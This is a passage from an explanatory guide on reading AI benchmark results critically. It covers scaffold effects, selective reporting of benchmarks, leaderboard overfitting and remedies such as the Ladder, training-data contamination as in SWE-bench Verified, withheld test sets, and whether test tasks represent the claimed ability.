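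These averages hide some large effects. With one Qwen model, OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other two scaffolds on a larger set of 445 tasks. A limit on the length of each response may partly explain this. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With a higher limit, OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, an increase that was not quite statistically significant. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) also found a large effect when context space was short. A scaffold that shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work raised complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

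The scaffold also changed which of two models scored higher in Liu and Han's results. In mini-SWE-agent, HY4-Preview solved 26 and 24 of the 45 hardest tasks in two runs, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 21 and 20. In OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 both times, while HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24. Some of this reversal could be luck, because seven models and three scaffolds allow 63 such comparisons. But Liu and Han found that OpenCode's advantage or disadvantage varied between models more than chance would predict, with p-values of 0.013 and 0.019 before any correction for multiple tests. They recommend that anyone who reports a difference between scaffolds name the model and run the same set-up again for comparison.

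## Ask which benchmarks were left out of the report

A developer can test a model fairly and report scores accurately but still mislead readers by leaving out the benchmarks on which the model did badly. Suppose a developer compares its model with a rival on 12 benchmarks, the two models are equally good at all of them, and the results are independent. On average, each model will lead on six. The developer's model has a 2.5% chance of a significant lead on each benchmark at the two-sided 0.05 level, so its chance of at least one such lead is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%.

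The developer can make a strong impression even without a significant lead. If the two models are equally good, the developer's will still lead on six or more of the 12 benchmarks 61% of the time, ignoring ties. The developer can then publish a table of six benchmarks on which its model leads. A reader who thought those six had been chosen in advance would calculate that an equally good model had only a 1 in 64 chance of leading on all of them. If each difference has a standard error of 1.5 points, as in the earlier paired comparison, the leads in the table would average about 1.2 points.

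Few models are equally good at everything. Suppose the two models are equal on average, but the true difference between them varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation as large as the standard error. The chance that the developer's model has at least one significant lead then rises from 26% to 65%. Many of those leads would be real, but they would not show that the model was better overall. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks, so models that do well on one tend to do well on others, but there are enough exceptions to give a developer some choice in which benchmarks to report.

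A table can also combine scores from several models. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Every score in such a table could be accurate even though no single model achieved them all.

### How many benchmarks developers share

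*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks it lists, 85 appeared in announcements from more than one developer.

| Developers that highlighted the benchmark | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 30 | 13.0% |
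| 3 | 23 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 6 or more | 17 | 7.4% |

Eighty-nine benchmarks each appeared in only one announcement, and even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half. Developers had also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, including ten from OpenAI.

Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers present it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements described it that way. Others used it as evidence of reasoning or of the ability to act as an agent. A developer that can decide what a benchmark measures after seeing the score has more ways to find a favourable result.

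These figures show that readers often cannot compare two models using their announcements alone. The figures do not measure how often developers hid bad results. Baack and colleagues did not cover model cards, the technical documents that accompany many releases, so a benchmark missing from an announcement may appear there. Independent tests fill only some of the gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), an analysis of public evaluation records, found that a result rarely comes from more than one source, and that when it does, the sources frequently disagree.

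### The benchmark lottery

Changing the list of tasks can change which model comes first, even if nobody intends to mislead. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed this with SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The researchers ranked about 55 models by their average score on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks, and six different models came first in at least one ranking. Many of the models were variants of one design, which probably made close results more common.

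The researchers found a similar pattern on Long Range Arena, which tests how well models handle long inputs. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks. It won because it did reasonably well on all of them. Averaging therefore favours well-rounded models, and a user who needs only one of the tasks might do better with another model.

Dehghani and colleagues call it "rigging the lottery" when researchers fit the benchmarks to their model. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a collection of datasets for classifying measurements taken over time. It takes a method that does much worse than a baseline on most of the datasets and a little better on a few. When only 20 chosen datasets are reported, the method appears to beat the baseline every time. The paper notes that when others use part of the archive without explanation, readers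 can't tell whether the choice depended on the results.

A report that covers many benchmarks can still mislead if they were chosen selectively. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that choosing particular datasets could greatly distort a model's apparent performance even as the number of reported datasets grew.

### Claims of better performance in medical imaging

Selective reporting makes a lead less convincing, and many leads are weak evidence even without it. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a major medical imaging conference. The papers covered classification, which assigns an image to a category, or segmentation, which outlines a structure such as an organ. More than 80% printed the best method's results in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the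 segmentation papers used a significance test.

For each paper that gave enough information, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. In classification, this depends on how many images each method got right that the other got wrong. Papers rarely reported these counts, so the researchers usually assumed that both methods were right on 67% of images, the median in their own tests of five methods on 12 tasks. They combined the counts with a prior that favoured neither method, drew many random values from the resulting distribution, and counted how often the second method was at least as good.

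The assumption can change the result, as in the earlier comparison of 395 and 379 correct answers out of 500. Both models solved 357 of the problems, and with that overlap this method gives a probability of about 2% that the second model is at least as good as the first. A reader who knew only the totals and assumed an overlap of 67%, or 335 problems, would get about 6%.

For segmentation, they used a similar formula for the average overlap between the software's outline and the correct one. They had to assume a correlation between the two methods and, often, estimate how much the scores varied.

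| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with enough information | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

The conclusions held when Christodoulou and colleagues assumed lower or higher levels of agreement between methods. A claim with a 10% chance of being false is still probably true, so the conclusions do not mean that 86% of the classification claims were false. But typical leads were very small for the amount of data. The median classification paper had 500 test images and a lead of one percentage point. For scores of 79% and 78% with a 67% overlap, their method gives a probability of about 32% that the claim is false.

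The calculation takes the reported results as they are, so any selection among versions or datasets would make a false claim more likely.

### Reasons to choose benchmarks freely

Developers have legitimate reasons to use different lists of benchmarks. One is saturation, which happens when most models score so high that a benchmark can no longer distinguish them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months. New abilities also need new tests. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found dated from 2025, so a list fixed in 2024 would have included none of them.

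Products also have different purposes. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall results predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. Several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests skill with images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. A company selling a coding assistant has good reason to report its SWE-bench Verified score and leave out its GeoBench score.

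Requiring every report to include the same benchmarks could also hold back research. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, once a standard language benchmark, involve comparing two pieces of text. Those tasks suited some model designs more than others, and researchers working on other designs still had to do well on GLUE to gain recognition.

These arguments justify leaving out benchmarks that have little to do with the claim, but not leaving out relevant ones because the model scored badly. A developer that claims to lead at coding should report every coding benchmark it ran, and one that claims to have the best model overall has to report the other benchmarks it ran as well.

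### A benchmark list fixed in advance

A developer can rule out this kind of selection by publishing its list of benchmarks before testing and then reporting every result. In the example with 12 benchmarks, readers would see the losses as well as the leads. To claim a win on any one benchmark, the developer would need a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004.

The developer could also name the average over all 12 benchmarks as its main comparison. If the 12 differences each have a standard error of 1.5 points and are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.43 points. The test would detect a true average lead of 1.2 points about 80% of the time.

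Written rules can make the choice of benchmarks easier to check. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a new model, describes how its developers chose 23 benchmarks from 44 candidates. They favoured those that appeared most often in 24 other model reports, and removed near duplicates and benchmarks that were both rarely reported and of low measured quality. The quality measure included how much answers changed between versions of a model saved near the end of training, so the developers had apparently run the candidates before they settled the list. Other people can check whether the developers followed the rules, but cannot be sure that the scores did not influence the rules.

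A fixed list can sometimes be short. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) tested ways to choose a few datasets that rank models in nearly the same order as a full collection. For time series classification, the ranking from five of 112 datasets had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. For recommender systems, their methods did little better than choosing datasets at random.

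If the developer published no list, a reader can compare the new results table with the one from the previous release. If a benchmark has disappeared, its old scores will usually show whether saturation is a likely reason.

### A composite index

An index combines many benchmarks into one number, even if different models have taken different tests. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the work. The index predicts each score with the formula

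score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the latent-trait method. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Unlike the latent-trait method, the index uses only the total score on each benchmark, because results for individual items are often unavailable.

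To fit the index, a computer starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on one scale, since their scores show which benchmarks are harder. Adding the same amount to every C and D would not change any prediction, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0. They also set its α to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande.

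The index can only use scores that somebody has reported. Suppose a model is tested on eight benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 1, and scores 60% on four and 40% on the others. If those difficulties stay fixed and the penalty is negligible, the model's estimated capability is 2.0 using all eight scores and about 2.4 using only the four higher ones. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so leaving out the four lower scores would raise the estimate by the equivalent of about nine months of progress.

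Epoch AI, which publishes an updated version covering 41 benchmarks, acknowledges that developers may report only their best scores. It reduces the problem by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report scores good or bad. It also requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

Developers could still influence the index in other ways. They can train their models to do well on its benchmarks, or create benchmarks that suit their models, which would count if the index adopted them. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight. When a model had scores from several test settings, their 2025 version used the highest one, which rewards developers who try more settings.

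Ho and colleagues also looked for signs of selective reporting or training aimed at benchmarks. They fitted the index separately to recent benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported and to those that none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions often produced gaps as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. This is some evidence against a very large effect across the industry. But the test used only 19 benchmarks and averaged over all the models, so it could easily have missed a modest effect or selective reporting by one company. A modest effect could still change the ranking of the top models, ten of which were within about 0.2 units of each other.

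According to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the company runs every benchmark in its indexes itself, so a developer cannot raise its score by withholding bad results. The company also publishes separate indexes for fields such as law and healthcare, which accounts for differences in what products are used for. Each index weights abilities by how often work in the field requires them. A buyer whose work is unusual for the field may therefore need different weights, which could change which model ranks first.

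## Find out whether the test items were seen or reused

A developer can fix the prompt, the scaffold and the list of benchmarks in advance and still report an inflated score if information about the test items has already reached the model. This can happen through adaptive reuse, when developers test on the same items many times and use earlier scores to guide later submissions. They can overfit this way without ever seeing an item's answer. Information can also reach the model through contamination, when the items or near copies of them are in its training data, and this can inflate even the model's first score. Most of the reassuring evidence concerns adaptive reuse and does not apply to contamination.

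### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

In 2015 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt described "wacky boosting", a way to raise a score on a public leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Suppose a contest asks for yes-or-no answers to a set of items, and the leaderboard shows the share of correct answers on 4,000 of them. A contestant submits many sets of random answers and keeps those that score at least 50%. For each item, the contestant then submits whichever answer is more common among the sets they kept.

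A random submission scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 0.8 points, so the submissions the contestant keeps average about 50.6%. Each kept submission is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given item, and the majority vote combines many of these small advantages.

| Random submissions | Expected score of the best one | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
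| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 700 | 52.5% | 59.3% |
| 5,000 | 52.9% | 73.6% |

The middle column shows the ordinary winner's curse, which grows very slowly. The majority vote gains much more because the contestant uses all the earlier scores to build the final submission. Blum and Hardt (2015) proved in *The Ladder* that the majority vote's advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items behind the public score. They also simulated the attack with 12,000 items, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. That score kept improving, while accuracy on the other 8,000 items stayed near 50%.

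Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places and limited how often contestants could submit. The rounding was far too fine to stop the attack, which works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, or 1.6 points here. Few developers would submit random answers, but many keep each change that raises their score and drop the rest, and some of the changes they keep will have helped only on the test items.

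### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what a contestant can learn from each submission. The contestant sees a new score only if the submission beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, so the contestant can't tell whether the latest attempt was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

The version that needs no tuning sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference between the two submissions, which is about 1.1 points for two random submissions on 4,000 items. This is a loose test, equivalent to a significance level of about 0.15, and Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated testing. It works because scores can rise by the margin only a limited number of times. Even without a margin, only about nine of 5,000 random submissions would set a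 new record, so the attacker has very little to combine.

When the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold. The Ladder's guaranteed limit on error grows by only about a quarter, because it depends on the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items.

Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings barely changed. Two entries in the private top ten swapped places, and three in the public top ten changed order. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants but doesn't show that it was needed.

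*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a flaw in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. A contestant can also get more feedback by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed to keep the error within a given limit rises in proportion to the number of accounts.

The reusable holdout is a more general remedy, for analysts who want to use the same held-back data to answer many different questions. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the analyst can use the training data freely but can query the held-back data only through a differentially private algorithm. Differential privacy guarantees mathematically that no single data point has much influence on the answers. One way to achieve it is to add random noise to each answer, which makes it harder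 to tell a slightly lucky submission from one that was not lucky.

A weaker form of the guarantee still holds when each question depends on earlier answers. The number of questions allowed grows roughly with the square of the number of data points in the held-back set, so doubling the set allows about four times as many questions. Hardt presents this as an alternative to preregistration, which he considers too restrictive for most modern data analysis.

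### Rebuilt test sets

The theory shows only how bad adaptive reuse could be. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how bad it is in practice, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of labelled images. Researchers had used both for almost a decade. If models had overfitted the old test images, they should do worse on new ones.

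The researchers tried to repeat the original procedures exactly. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same source as the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them instead of students, who had labelled the first version. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images from Flickr with upload dates similar to the originals and hired online workers, who followed the original instructions.

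Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, as mentioned earlier, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. These drops were too large to be due to chance, because the new scores had a margin of error of only about 1 point. So either the models had adapted to the old images, or the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models to tell whether scores fell because models had been adapted to the old test images or because the new images were harder. Newer models came out of more years of tuning on the same test images, so they should have lost the most if adaptation were the cause, but they lost less. On ImageNet, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The researchers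 also recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly when they used only the easiest of their candidate images, which supports the view that the new images were harder.

This is strong evidence against severe overfitting, but it assumes that newer models had adapted more and covers only models available by early 2019. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models using more careful labels for the ImageNet images. Scores on the old and new labels rose together at first, but the relationship weakened as models improved. Some of the later models' apparent progress may have come from matching quirks in the original labels.

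### Over one hundred Kaggle competitions

Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the competition. The private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. Neither part should be harder, so public scores that are consistently higher than private ones are a sign of overfitting.

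*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private results agreed closely across all submissions. In the exception, the split between public and private test data was not properly random. Even among the top 10% of submissions, which should be the most overfitted, the gaps between public and private scores were mostly about 1 point or less. Four other competitions had larger average gaps, but these had very small test sets or, in one case, data from only seven people.

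The researchers also found many more small p-values for the gaps than chance would produce. The p-values were usually smallest among the top 10% of submissions and largest among each team's first submission, the pattern adaptive overfitting would produce. Even small gaps could give small p-values because the test sets were so large. In one contest on insurance purchases, with nearly 200,000 test examples, a gap of 1 point is about four standard errors. The p-values also assume that each submission had its own random split, but all the submissions shared one.

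There was probably some overfitting in the Kaggle competitions, but too little to matter for most purposes. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against it. Many language-model benchmarks are far smaller, including SWE-bench Verified with 500 tasks and AIME'24 with 30, so the Kaggle results are weaker evidence about overfitting on them.

Other cases show overfitting more clearly. In a competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other competitions with large gaps, but some were chosen because their gaps were the largest, so they do not show how common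 the problem is.

### Why similar models overfit less

One explanation for these results is that most models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would be 62%.

Agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 at the models' average accuracy of 75.6%. As with similar versions of one model, this correlation reduces the winner's curse, here by a little more than a third.

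Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within 1 point of the truth. The standard calculation gives 257,397 models, and accounting for similarity between the models raises this about fourfold. Both figures assume that nobody used earlier scores to choose later models. If developers did, similarity still helps, but the guarantee is weaker because it has to cover every model they might have built if the earlier scores had been different.

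Developers' habits may also protect against overfitting to the test set. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who uses the test set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last is in effect following the Ladder. A developer who lets software make thousands of small adjustments in response to the score has no such protection.

### Rankings and accuracies

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from this research that model rankings tend to replicate on new data but accuracies do not. He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

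His most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping it the same size. They filled it with noisy material from the web and trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the experiment compared six algorithms. A random ordering of six would match a given ranking once in 720 tries on average.

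The result is good evidence that ImageNet identified real improvements in model design. It is weaker evidence that ImageNet can correctly rank models with similar scores, because the designs spanned years of progress. On Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet, the model that had ranked first came third and the one that had ranked fourth came first, though their new scores were almost identical. Hardt also warns that this stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding weak models can change the order at the top.

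### Whether a leaderboard is a severe test

Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this evidence at a conference at Emory University in March 2025. Mayo, who gave a talk there, describes the debate in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* The philosopher Ben Jantzen compared leaderboards to p-hacking, or trying analyses until one is statistically significant. He argued that contestants can raise their scores without improving their models, so leaderboards as usually used are not a severe test. Mayo replied that competitions have safeguards, such as hidden test data and limits on submissions.

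Ben Recht, who worked on both the ImageNet and Kaggle studies, was not worried. According to Mayo, he accepts that his own mathematical analysis predicts overfitting, but says he doesn't see it in practice and "has no idea why". Mayo was undecided. She thought either the analysis did not fit real competitions or contestants were not exploiting the leaderboard, and she asked whether anyone had ever been caught doing so. She also noticed the small p-values in the Kaggle study but acknowledged that the differences behind them might be small.

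The Higgs competition partly answers her question, since the team there openly tuned its entry to the public score, though not with random guesses. The competition and the simulated attack both support Jantzen's concern about public leaderboards. The Kaggle study supports Recht on how much such tuning usually matters. A model no better than its rivals would be very unlikely to lead by 10 points on a large public test. A lead of half a point could easily come from adaptive reuse, so a contestant should confirm it on private data.

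In a comment on Mayo's post, the statistician Christian Hennig argued that competitions were less of a problem than papers in which researchers tune their own method carefully, barely tune the alternatives, and present the comparison as a general result. A private test set would not correct this bias, because the weaker tuning would lower the alternatives' scores there too.

### Why training on the web changes the problem

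In the ImageNet and Kaggle studies, researchers generally knew what data a model had trained on, and the test answers were not part of it. Information about those answers could reach the model only through scores. Developers now train language models on enormous collections of web pages, which may include a benchmark's questions, its answers and discussions of both. As Hardt notes, an evaluator cannot know or control what data such a model was trained on.

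The factors used to explain why reuse did little harm do not protect against leaked answers. Limiting submissions does not help if the model already has the answers, and adding items does not help because a developer can download 10,000 items as easily as 100. Similarity between models could even be misleading, since models that learned the same leaked answers would agree more often.

In an early test of the problem, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, used new items, much as Recht and colleagues had. In 2024 they had people write roughly a thousand school mathematics problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, and called the set GSM1k. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little difference. If the new problems had been harder, the strongest models should have done worse too, unless the added difficulty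 was too slight to affect them. Those models are now out of date, so we cannot tell from these results how contaminated current models are.

### Training for the test task

A model can also have an advantage without having seen any test item. A developer may train it on thousands of multiple-choice science questions because popular benchmarks use that format. Another developer may train an equally able model on ordinary text. The first model will probably score higher, and a search for leaked items would find nothing.

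Hardt compares this to two students, one of whom is weaker but has prepared better for the exam. He proposes training every model briefly on the same practice questions before the test, so that all are equally prepared. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 66%, but after this training A scores 72% and B scores 75%. Model B's lower initial score was then probably due to less practice with the task.

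Which comparison is more useful depends on the claim. The original scores are better for someone who plans to use a model as it comes, because A's preparation is part of the product. Someone who wants to know which training method produces a more capable model should look at the scores after equal preparation, but to get them the evaluator needs enough access to train both models, which companies often do not allow.

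### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public code repositories and have public solutions. OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. It argued in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

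Some of the evidence that models had seen test items came from tasks they should not have been able to solve. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that required details missing from the task description. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter with a particular name, and the model's written reasoning included that name and the software version that introduced it.

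This suggests that the model had learned about the repository's later history, perhaps from release notes, but it may not have seen the benchmark's copy of the task. The effect could be large compared with recent progress. Thirty-one tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months.

OpenAI also tested whether models could recall the tasks. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the official fix and the tests, then had GPT-5 question another model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much specific information the other model revealed. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not told the other model too much. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

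All three models questioned, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced an official fix or exact wording for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, gave details of the task and its fix.

OpenAI showed that contamination exists, but it didn't publish the share of tasks that each model recalled or an estimate of how many points contamination added. It reported that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but widely discussed tasks may also be easier, so this difference could overstate the effect of exposure. Epoch AI still publishes results for the benchmark but now labels it "Flawed".

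A benchmark with little contamination can still be a poor test. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, after using the same procedure and finding fewer and milder cases of recall there. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### How contamination detectors work, and how they fail

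Every method of detecting contamination relies on indirect signs, except a search of the training data itself, which usually only the developer can do.

| Method | Sign of contamination | Possible false alarm | Possible miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data | A long passage matches an item | The item quotes a common text | The data contain a paraphrase or translation |
| Ask the model to recall an item | It gives details that were not in the prompt | The details were easy to guess | It learned the answer but does not recite the text |
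| Measure how predictable the text is to the model | The original wording is far more predictable than a reworded version | The original is simply more natural | It has seen several versions |
| Compare old items with new ones | It does better on the old items | The new items are harder | The new items closely resemble the old |
| Look for a canary string, a unique code placed in the benchmark's files | It can complete the code | The code appeared in an article about the benchmark | People copied the items without the code |

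One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it can be to interpret recall. The prompt to GPT-5.2 included an excerpt from a task description, which said that a login function should not query the database when the username was missing. The model produced a fix that stopped early if either the username or the password was missing, exactly as the official version does. A good programmer could have guessed the username check. The password check is better evidence of recall because the excerpt did not mention it.

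Even a fairly accurate detector can produce many false alarms. Suppose it catches 70% of contaminated items and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On a benchmark of 500 items, 50 of them contaminated, it would flag about 35 contaminated items and 23 clean ones, and miss 15. If no items were contaminated, it would still flag about 25.

An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the detector flags items that the model cannot have seen, such as items written after its training ended. OpenAI did not report this rate, though the weaker results on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that its procedure does not flag everything. To check a clean result, the evaluator could train a small model on some of the items and see whether the detector flags them, because a method that misses known contamination gives little reassurance when it finds none.

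### Withheld test sets

The most direct protection is to keep the items away from developers. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that does this, called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST's overview (2026), organisations can submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment so that developers cannot train on the items. It plans to publish a leaderboard with the model, task, metric, score and a measure of uncertainty for each result.

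AITE began with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Defense One (2026) reported that the first evaluations would start in August. NIST plans four phases of growth and eventually hopes to have hundreds of tests. Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a poor result need not take part.

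Keeping items secret prevents contamination only if they were not already public in another form. Secrecy also makes faults in the items harder to find. Outside engineers could examine the tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they were public, but users of a secret benchmark have to trust its owner to check the items.

Keeping test items secret does not prevent adaptive reuse, because every published score reveals a little about them. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition based on visual puzzles, acknowledged this risk. By 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If 10,000 systems each had a true success rate of 50% and their scores were independent, the best would score about 69% by luck alone. Real systems' scores are not independent, so the inflation would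 be smaller, but 100 tasks is far fewer than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. The owner of a withheld benchmark can reduce the risk by limiting submissions, reporting scores only for clear improvements, and keeping a second set of items for a single final test.

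## Decide whether the tasks stand for the ability

A benchmark score can mislead, even if the model has never seen the items, when the items are the wrong tasks for the claim. Suppose a developer claims its model can do office work and tests it on 100 items from each of five task families.

| Task family | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Summarising documents | 95% |
| Drafting emails | 92% |
| Answering questions about company policy | 90% |
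| Correcting spreadsheets | 60% |
| Scheduling meetings | 55% |

The average is 78%. If the 500 items are independent draws from one population, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 4 points. That margin is reasonable for a claim about these five task families, but office work includes many others.

For a claim about office work in general, the sample is only the five families. Their success rates have a standard deviation of 19.2 points, so the standard error of the average is 19.2/√5, or 8.6 points. Five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so statisticians multiply the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96. The resulting interval extends about 24 points either side of the average, from 54% to 102%. The upper limit is impossible, which suggests that five families are too few for the normal approximation.

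### Why more items do not help

If the developer wrote 50,000 items for the same five families, the first interval would shrink to about 0.4 points either way. The second would shrink only from about 24 points to 23, because nearly all of its width comes from differences between families. Spreading the original 500 items over 20 families would narrow the second interval more, to about 9.5 points either way if those families varied as much as the first five.

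Even these wider intervals assume that the developer drew the families at random from all office work. Developers usually choose tasks that are easy to write and to grade automatically, and a model may score higher on such tasks than on the rest. Suppose the model's true average over all office work is 65%. Extra items reduce the score's variance but not its bias, so with 50,000 items the developer would report a very precise 78% that was still 13 points too high.

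The right average also depends on the user. A user who spends half the day scheduling meetings, and divides the rest equally among the other four families, should expect a success rate of about 70%. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tried different weights for the items in four benchmarks. Scores changed by up to 10%, and one model moved five places in a ranking of 14. They based the weights on patterns in the models' answers or on random draws, so the results show how much a ranking can depend on the weights, but not which ranking a particular user needs.

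An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes an agent that scored 43.1% overall but succeeded on 61.3% of tasks on a social forum and only 14.6% of content management tasks. The content management tasks had little weight in the total. Publishing the success rate for each type of task takes little extra work and lets readers apply their own weights.

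### The fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named a mistake of this kind the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment by Edmund Coleman that Clark used to illustrate it. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. An experimenter chooses some of each, happens to pick easy nouns, and finds that people spell nouns significantly better. A second experimenter picks different words and finds the opposite. Testing more people would make both results more significant, because each experimenter has measured a real difference between those particular words.

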